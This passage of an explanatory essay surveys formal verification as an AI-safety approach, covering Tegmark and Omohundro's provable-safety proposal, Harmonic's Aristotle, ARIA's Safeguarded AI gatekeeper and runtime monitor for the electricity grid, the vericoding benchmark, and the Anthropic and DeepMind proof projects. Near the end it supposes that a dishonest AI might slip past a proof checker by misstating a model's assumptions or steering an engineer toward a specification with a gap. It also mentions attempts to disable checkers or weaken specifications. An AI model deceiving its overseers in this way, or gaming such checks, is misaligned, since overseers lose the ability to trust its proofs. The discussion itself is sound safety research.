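3. **Prove the hardware correct.** The processor must run only that controller, and the valves that release the chemicals must open only on its command.
4. **Prove that tampering fails.** Sensors monitor temperature, pressure, electric fields and so on. When they detect an intrusion, the device erases its cryptographic keys, without which it can't operate. Tegmark and Omohundro would like a proof that the sensors detect every physically possible attack.

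The guarantee still assumes that the board's list is safe, that nobody has stolen its signing key, and that the models of the valves and sensors are accurate. It also doesn't cover older synthesisers without these locks. Even if the machine worked perfectly, an attacker could order approved fragments and join them in an ordinary laboratory, and the theorem would still be true. To prevent this, the board must leave out fragments that someone could assemble into a pathogen, and identifying them requires knowledge of biology.

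Tegmark and Omohundro would restrict AI chips in a similar way. "Mortal" AI would have an expiry date, and "geofenced" hardware would run only in permitted places. Such proofs depend on the clock and the location sensor being accurate. Someone with a radio transmitter can imitate GPS satellites, for example. Tegmark and Omohundro recognize the general problem and want the system to be able to check several sensors against each other.

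### The same method as Harmonic, for a different purpose

In Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, as in Aristotle, an untrusted AI searches for proofs and a small program checks them. They would never let the AI write the checker. They also recommend dividing proofs into smaller goals, as Aristotle does with lemmas. If each extra symbol doubles the number of candidate proofs, there are about a trillion candidates for a 40-symbol proof, but only about two million in total for two 20-symbol proofs.

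They want people to write the specifications, with AI assistance, whereas Harmonic also lets the AI write them.

The larger difference is the purpose of the proof. *One month in*, an early Harmonic progress report, gives the company's long-term goal as "verifying all of the world's reasoning". Tegmark and Omohundro want to use proofs to control actions, so that an AI without a proof can't run at all. By contrast, code that a programmer hasn't verified with Aristotle still runs. Harmonic's launch statement called verifiable reasoning necessary for aligned AI, but the company's product page makes no such claim.

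The two efforts overlap most in cybersecurity, where Tegmark and Omohundro would begin because the specifications are easier than "don't drive humanity extinct". They consider it quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, but it is harder than it looks. Heartbleed, which they cite, leaked passwords and keys, and a thief could log in with a stolen key without violating that specification.

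### Tensordyne's chip and attacks on the hardware

Tensordyne builds chips and data-centre systems for running AI models. According to Harmonic, Aristotle found bugs "110,000 cycles deep" in the hardest block of a Tensordyne design. A cycle is one tick of the chip's clock, so a bug that deep shows up only after a long sequence of steps. A chip running at one gigahertz completes 110,000 cycles in about a tenth of a millisecond, so the bug can still appear almost at once in use. Simulation can run for that many cycles, but only on the inputs engineers choose to try. Tensordyne's Jonathan Ko says in a testimonial that his colleagues can now verify state spaces that would be "unthinkable with traditional tools".

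Harmonic offers proofs of "safety" and "liveness" for Verilog. In chip design, safety means that the circuit never enters a specified bad state, and liveness means that something required eventually happens, such as a reply to every request. Neither property restricts which AI the chip may run, so a correct chip can still run a dangerous model. Tegmark and Omohundro, by contrast, want AI chips to check for a proof before running a model.

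Verilog also describes only the chip's logic. Tegmark and Omohundro cite an attack that hides a tiny capacitor in the physical chip. A rare instruction charges the capacitor until it opens a backdoor. Every theorem about the Verilog would remain true even if a factory added the capacitor.

Verified software has the same weakness. Researchers proved that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, is correct if the hardware behaves as specified. But the Meltdown flaw, disclosed in 2018, let programs on many Intel processors read kernel memory through side effects of instructions the processor ran ahead of time, and seL4's developers had to add a countermeasure. Another attack, Rowhammer, repeatedly accesses one row of a memory chip until bits flip in neighbouring rows, which can make even a provably correct program fail by corrupting its data.

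In a comment under Ammann's post, Omohundro says that proofs about the software are enough if attackers can use only a device's intended digital channels. Protecting against physical attacks requires a model of the device and a proof that it is secure against a defined class of attackers, which he says goes beyond today's common practice. In 2023 he and Tegmark listed a framework for such proofs as an open problem. The framework would have to limit the error that comes from treating a physical object as a computation. Aristotle's work for Tensordyne avoids this problem because it goes no lower than the Verilog code.

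### Dickson's objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. Engineers formally verified software for the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, but the proof didn't cover the landing itself or transistor faults in the computer. By one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions, so even perfect verification of the software would leave the other 80%.

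Ammann replies that a model doesn't have to be exact. It can put an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the temperature. She wants a "sound overapproximation", which allows for everything the real system might do and perhaps more. A proof about such a model also holds for the real system. But it is hard to show that the model leaves nothing out, especially attacks that nobody has thought of, and her suggestion of monitoring the running system only partly solves this. Harmonic's theorems depend on models too, but the objection is milder there because people designed C and Verilog and wrote down how they should behave.

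Dickson also accuses advocates of promising failure rates of 0%. Ammann calls this a false dichotomy, because a guarantee can be a proved upper limit on the failure rate of, say, 1%. Her reply defends GS AI better than it defends Tegmark and Omohundro, who wrote that breaking a provable contract would be "provably physically impossible".

The disagreement is sharpest over DNA. Dickson says that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a human body of some 36 trillion cells for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such proposals require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Ammann would model each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of a human cell, checking only whether any of them can get the virus into the cell.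 She concedes that this is beyond current capabilities and would also rule out some useful gene therapies. Her test could also miss DNA that does harm without entering cells by itself, such as a toxin gene or, in Dickson's example, a sequence that someone inserts with the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

Omohundro's approved list is a better answer because it leaves the biological judgments to the board. But the proof then shows much less, only that the machine makes nothing outside the list. Harmonic avoids this dispute because its theorems don't define harm to people.

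Dickson thinks that accurate models would need impossibly detailed data about the starting state of the world. Google's map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. This is his weakest point because, as Ammann says, only exact predictions need complete data, and a limit can hold for a range of starting conditions. Aristotle's proofs already establish results for a range of conditions when they cover every possible input.

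Dickson agrees that AI will help prove theorems but doubts that it will help much with models and specifications until superintelligence arrives, which would be too late. Ammann expects AI assistants to help experts write models that people can still audit. As evidence of progress, she cites a rise from 26% to 63% in a year on MiniF2F. Harmonic reported 90% on its own revised version of the test. These scores measure theorem proving, where Dickson already expected progress.

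One of his objections does apply to Harmonic's chip work. A buyer can check a proof about a design but can't easily check whether the machine they receive matches that design. Ammann suggests cryptographic certificates that tie a proof to a particular system, but admits that they require untampered hardware. Tensordyne's customers face the same problem. The problem is smaller for C code, because anyone with the source code and the proof can recheck the proof and compile the code.

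*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an older objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, that a safety proof might become irrelevant "when physics next gets revised". Ammann limits GS AI to systems that can't discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. Tegmark and Omohundro set no such limit, and claim their method works no matter how superintelligent the AI is.

A commenter under Ammann's post, apparently Hatfield-Dodds, called the agenda "vaporware". He complained that advocates talk about well-understood, closed domains when defending its feasibility, and about powerful near-future AI when defending its importance. Another commenter replied that the GS AI paper was less than a year old and that funders were already backing projects to test it. The complaint about shifting domains is still fair, and Ammann herself considers GS AI unpromising for chatbots.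 Harmonic has a working product, so "vaporware" doesn't apply to it. But Hatfield-Dodds also said that verified software, which he welcomes, is no substitute for work on AI safety, and that counts against the grander language of Harmonic's launch.

### The vericoding benchmark

The 2023 paper listed building a large database of programs with specifications and proofs among its open problems. Tegmark has since helped build something close to it. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) presents 12,504 formal specifications: 7,141 in Lean, 3,029 in Dafny and 2,334 in Verus, a verification tool for Rust. In vericoding, an AI receives a specification and must write both the program and the proof.

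The success rates Tegmark gave in his talk come from this benchmark, and they count a task as solved if any of nine language models solved it. The best single models did considerably worse:

| Language | At least one model | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus (Rust) | 44% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 27% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

Each model usually had five attempts and received error messages between them. Dafny passes much of the proof to an automatic solver, while in Lean the model must supply more of the steps. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that models scored low in Lean partly because the Lean they trained on was mostly mathematics, not code verification. The models date from 2025, so their scores probably understate what current models can do.

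The team also tested verification alone, where the program already exists. On 782 Dafny tasks, they report a rise from 68% in June 2024 to 96%. The 68% is for one model and the 96% is for several combined, so the fairer comparison is with the best single model, which reached 89%.

Specifications were a problem here too. The team's software rejected attempts to switch off the proof checker or replace a requirement with one that is trivially true, but when the researchers checked a sample of successful solutions by hand, they found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language.

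Bursuc and colleagues motivate the benchmark by the harm from buggy software, such as the update that caused the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, rather than by the need to control AGI. Harmonic's market is preventing such bugs, and some of the benchmark's tasks are nearly the same as Harmonic's. It includes 62 tasks on big-number arithmetic, the subject of Harmonic's work on LibTomMath, and at least one model solved 48% of these in Dafny, 13% in Lean and 5% in Verus.

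Both groups also used VERINA. At least one vericoding model solved 25% of the benchmark's 189 tasks in Lean, while Harmonic reports that Aristotle settled 96.8%. The gap exaggerates Aristotle's lead because Aristotle received finished programs and also got credit for refutations, while the vericoding models had to write the programs.

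## ARIA's Safeguarded AI: from gatekeeper to verification tools

David Dalrymple, known as davidad, was first author on the 2024 Guaranteed Safe AI paper. To try out the idea, he designed and directed Safeguarded AI, a £59 million publicly funded programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme began in mid-2024 and will end in late 2027. Within two years, ARIA had cancelled the plan to train a specialised AI, given up on early agreement about gatekeepers, and turned to tools for verifying software, the kind of product Harmonic now sells.

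### The 2024 plan

The original plan had a political aim as well as a technical one. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised programme thesis of May 2026, describes the plan as an attempt to show that the most advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped the demonstration would build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a gatekeeper, a verified layer that allows only actions that carry a safety guarantee.

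ARIA divided the work into three areas. The first, scaffolding, was to produce the languages and software for writing world models, safety specifications and proofs. The second, machine learning, was to train AI to use them. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page, up to five teams would spend three and a half months preparing full proposals, and one non-profit with strong governance and security would then receive £18 million.

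The third area was applications, such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine British teams were working in this area by April 2025. One application team, led by the chief executive and chief technology officer of the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains operate.

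### A gatekeeper for the electricity grid

An electricity grid has to match supply and demand from second to second. When demand runs ahead, generators slow down and the grid's frequency, normally 50 hertz in Britain, falls. The operator tries to keep it within half a hertz of that. Suppose a powerful AI could do this more cheaply by choosing better which batteries and power stations to call on. In a much simplified version, a gatekeeper would work like this:

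1. **Model the grid.** Let x be the distance from 50 hertz, u the change the controller makes over the next second, and w the effect of events nobody controls. The engineers assume that w never exceeds 0.1 hertz in either direction:

```
x_next = x + u + w,   |w| ≤ 0.1
```

2. **Specify what is acceptable.** Here the specification is |x| ≤ 0.5 at every step. A realistic one might limit the probability of a blackout, compared with what would happen if the AI did nothing.
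3. **Let the AI design the controllers.** The main controller can be a neural network that nobody understands. The backup is simple and always removes a fifth of the deviation, so u = −0.2x.
4. **Verify the backup.** If |x| ≤ 0.5, then after one step of the backup the deviation is at most 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5. The backup can therefore keep the grid within its limits indefinitely.
5. **Monitor every command.** A runtime monitor passes the main controller's command only if |x + u| ≤ 0.4, which leaves room for the worst disturbance. Otherwise the backup acts.

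Suppose the frequency is 50.3 hertz and the AI issues a command to raise it by 0.05. The predicted value is 50.35, so the monitor lets the command through. If the command is to raise it by 0.15 instead, the predicted value is 50.45, and a disturbance could push it to 50.55. The monitor therefore blocks the command, and the backup lowers the frequency by 0.06.

The proof doesn't require the main controller to be competent or well-intentioned. In this model, even a hostile AI can't push the frequency out of bounds, but it could still overload a power line or wear out the batteries because the specification doesn't cover either.

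The assumption about w is the weakest part. On 9 August 2019, after a lightning strike, an offshore wind farm and a gas power station in England lost output almost at the same time. The operator held enough reserve to cover the loss of the largest single generator, but not the combined loss. The frequency fell to 48.8 hertz and about a million customers lost power. A gatekeeper that assumed no loss larger than a single generator would have had a valid proof, and the same blackout could still have happened. Ammann also wants the monitor to check whether observations still fit the model, but in this case the alarm would come too late to prevent the disturbance.

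A real grid has far too many interacting parts for a proof of three lines. Ammann expects that a conventional proof may be out of reach when a neural network is in control, and proposes neural certificates, which are functions that an AI learns and a small checker then verifies. One type, a supermartingale, gives each state of the system a number V(x) that satisfies three conditions:

```
V(x) ≥ 0               in every state
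V(x) ≥ 1               in every unsafe state
E[V(x_next)] ≤ V(x)    in every state
```

The third condition is that V never rises on average. If all three hold, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from x is at most V(x), so a starting value of 0.001 guarantees a risk of no more than one in a thousand, relative to the model. As with Aristotle's proofs, finding V is the hard part, and nobody has to trust whatever found it. But the checker must confirm the conditions in every state, and a continuous system has infinitely many, so the check also requires serious mathematics.

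### Why ARIA changed course

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, a November 2025 interview, davidad explained why he had stopped the machine-learning area. Every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by the nonprofit METR showed the same trend. He now thought that many of the abilities ARIA wanted to pay for would soon emerge without its help, and that he would probably have rejected every bidder. When ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the area immediately, davidad, who hadn't realised this was possible so close to the deadline, quickly agreed, and the £18 million went to verification tools.

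ARIA then dropped its second round of applications in cyber-physical systems, where software controls physical processes, but let the first-round teams finish their projects. ARIA says on its *Safeguarded AI* programme page that AI progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". The gatekeeper was meant to be a safer alternative to a general-purpose chat service. Once companies were offering the dangerous capabilities to the public, a successful demonstration of the gatekeeper on a power grid would have had much less influence on how people got access to those capabilities.

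As a further reason, Ammann says in the 2026 thesis that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA therefore decided to make society more resilient to powerful AI. This is a considerable retreat, because a gatekeeper controls what an AI can do, whereas verified software only makes some of its targets harder to attack, and an unrestricted AI can look for others.

Ammann, who had effectively been running the programme alongside davidad, became its director in 2026, and davidad became technical adviser. ARIA says its conviction in the programme's vision is unchanged. But in the November interview, davidad made a more modest case for formal methods than the one he had co-written in 2024. He wanted to use them to protect critical infrastructure, to help people oversee AI research, and to give AI models a training signal that is hard to cheat. He didn't argue there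 that AI must have a formal guarantee to be safe. His leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, whose communications have moved from dedicated wires to the internet.

Davidad hoped that leading AI companies would train models on ARIA's open-source tools and examples, and that the better models would then make the tools more useful. He called this "a win-win", but the training would also make the models better at formal reasoning for any purpose.

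### Cybersecurity first

The May 2026 thesis has two areas, tooling and applications, and the applications begin with cybersecurity. In its call for proposals, ARIA argues that attackers have a structural advantage because defenders must secure every way in, while an attacker needs only one chain of flaws that works. AI makes such flaws easier to find. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an essay from ARIA, discusses whether AI-assisted proof is ready for an effort on the scale of the Y2K repairs, when organisations around the world fixed their software before the year 2000.

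HACMS, a programme at the American defence research agency DARPA, is a good precedent. It put formally verified components, including the seL4 kernel, into real vehicles, among them a manned helicopter, and the components withstood sustained attacks by professional testers. But the effort of writing proofs scaled poorly with the size of the system. ARIA, whose chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, led HACMS, is betting that AI will change this.

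ARIA has since awarded £22 million to eight projects, with targets ranging from software that confines AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. It is also accepting further proposals, and Innovate UK Business Connect's notice of the call, *ARIA*, lists funding of £2.5–3.5 million per team. Teams work in eight-week sprints, must state their threat model and assumptions, and must hand each verified system to a separate team that tries to break it. This last requirement is valuable because an attacker can expose false assumptions that a proof can't reveal. Of these targets, confining AI agents is the closest to the original gatekeeper, but the AI's surroundings are reduced to a computer system.

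### ARIA's tools and Harmonic's product

ARIA and Harmonic now start from the same problem, that AI writes more code than people can check. Both have AI write proofs and a small trusted program check them. Harmonic sells this kind of verification for C and Verilog. ARIA wants a common mathematical language for a much wider range of systems, including ones with continuous motion, random events, neural controllers and uncertainty that nobody can assign probabilities to.

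The thesis requires only that the set of possible states be σ-compact. Roughly, this means that a sequence of bounded, well-behaved pieces can cover it, as the intervals from −1 to 1, −2 to 2 and so on cover the whole number line. Ammann compares the ambition to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, on which most business databases are still based. The comparison gives a fair idea of how much ARIA is attempting in three and a half years, which is very little time to build a foundation of that kind.

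ARIA also wants to keep proofs in a database built for AI agents instead of in text files. Many agents would work on their own copies, and the database would accept a change only with a proof that the change breaks nothing. Proof checking would run in parallel, close to the language model. That would be faster, but a more complex checker has more places for bugs, and even Lean's much simpler kernel had several bugs in 2026.

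Safeguarded AI's tooling will be open source or permissively licensed by default, though application teams may keep parts of their work proprietary. Harmonic runs a commercial service. The difference matters more for finding new proofs than for checking finished ones, because customers can check proofs in Lean without Harmonic's help. If Harmonic closed, its customers would keep their old proofs but would need another prover whenever they changed the code.

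ARIA adds the most in its work on specifications. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifying and modelling the system. They discuss an engineer at Anthropic who had an AI formalise a software kit in Lean and got 16 bug-fixing changes from a couple of short prompts. They consider this good news, but it doesn't establish whether the code is correct. ARIA is paying for software that helps people write and audit specifications, for example by showing them surprising cases that a draft would allow.

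ARIA also funds research on who should choose them. On the grid, somebody must decide how much blackout risk is acceptable, how much to pay to reduce it, and whose power is cut first. ARIA is interested in public deliberation and in mathematical bargaining methods for combining conflicting preferences. This is the Guaranteed Safe AI paper's first criterion, which Harmonic leaves to its customers. Another project studies trust between organisations, such as how a regulator can tell that a proof applies to the system a company actually runs, if necessary without seeing the company's secrets.

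ARIA assumes that AI agents can speed up formal work without anyone having to trust them blindly, but Ammann acknowledges that how much they help depends on how aligned and reliable they are. She lists as an open question whether to assume that leading models will stay "reasonably steerable through 2030". A proof checker stops a dishonest AI from passing off a false proof, but not from falsely suggesting that w stays below 0.1 or steering a tired engineer towards a specification with a gap. Harmonic faces the same risk whenever Aristotle writes the theorem as well as the proof.

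### Claude's proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic published results from a collaboration with the verification company Theorem that tested davidad's forecast fairly directly. Anthropic's general-purpose model, Claude, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. All were in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs software on huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes, so each already had at least one harness, a short program that passes an input to the library.

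*Pre-QED* (2026) explains how the proofs work. The pipeline compiles a library and its harness into one program for RISC-V, a type of processor. It then combines the program with a mathematical model of RISC-V and Linux and automatically generates the specification, which is essentially that the fuzz test always passes. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, and Rocq's kernel checks it.

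Each proof covers every input under 64 megabytes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the proven property as a normal exit with no crash or memory-safety error. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, and fuzzing would probably have missed them.

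No person or AI writes the specification by hand, so nobody can mistranslate it, but it covers very little. *Pre-QED* shows that such a proof applies to a single way of using the library and can hold while the library is still buggy. For example, if a harness opens a document, reads it and closes it, the proof doesn't cover an application that opens two documents at once. A library can also return wrong answers without crashing. OpenNET reports one case in which Claude went further, proving that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard.

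### Google DeepMind and Signal

Google DeepMind attempted a much richer specification the following month. Its Gemini-based system, AlphaProof Code, verified parts of the code behind the messaging app Signal. Signal's protocol also protects WhatsApp and Google Messages, but DeepMind didn't check the software of those apps.

According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the researchers linked Signal's library to a small command-line program and verified the compiled result. The theorems cover setting up a conversation between two people and exchanging messages. They establish that, against an attacker without a quantum computer, messages stay confidential and authentic, stealing current keys doesn't expose earlier messages, and a conversation can become secure again after a theft. These guarantees rest on stated assumptions about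 the basic cryptographic operations. A separate symbolic proof, which treats those operations as ideal, covers the secrecy of the opening handshake against a future quantum attacker.

AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof in a four-week project, though the summary in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives the figure as "over three million". The proof depends on about 26,000 trusted lines, roughly one for every 250 lines of proof, which contain the security specifications and the model of the processor's machine code. Auditing them is feasible but laborious, since someone who reads 100 trusted lines an hour would need 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks.

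The researchers found no new vulnerabilities. To test the method, they put two long-fixed bugs back into the code, and the system proved that each one broke a security theorem. Two bugs are a small sample, but the result is reassuring because the specification was strong enough to catch real mistakes, unlike the theorem about the larger of two numbers, which a + b satisfied. Schneier (2026), in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, welcomed the project as "a good thing".

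The verification also has significant gaps, which *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* lists as group chats, the Android and iPhone apps, key generation, and side channels such as timing. An attacker who can predict badly generated keys can read the messages even if every theorem holds. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, complains that people mean very different things when they call software "formally verified". Anthropic's and DeepMind's results support this complaint, since both are proofs about compiled code but one concerns crashes and the other secrecy.

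### What general models leave for ARIA and Harmonic

Davidad's decision to cancel the machine-learning area looks right. Within a year, general models were writing proofs far larger than people could write by hand, and a non-profit with £18 million would have struggled to keep up. The same results also raise the question of whether the new tools ARIA funded instead are needed, since Anthropic and DeepMind managed with Rocq and Lean, which were designed for people. ARIA may still be right that larger systems need something new. Its strongest argument is that neither company attempted physical or random systems, but it has put cybersecurity, where the companies are already strong, ahead of them.

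Harmonic has also become less distinctive. Klaus and colleagues had already used Aristotle alongside a competing prover, and smaller firms can now build on general models. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof, made with leading models under expert guidance, about a complete program for x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers. Like the Anthropic and DeepMind proofs, it concerns machine code, whereas Aristotle's C proofs cover only the source code.

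Harmonic still has commercial advantages. It offers a ready-made service and chip verification, and its customers can ask for any property they can describe, whereas Anthropic's pipeline mainly verifies that programs don't crash. At launch, Harmonic claimed that checkable reasoning would make its models "fundamentally safe" in ways that other models are not. That claim is harder to defend now that Claude and Gemini also produce machine-checked proofs.
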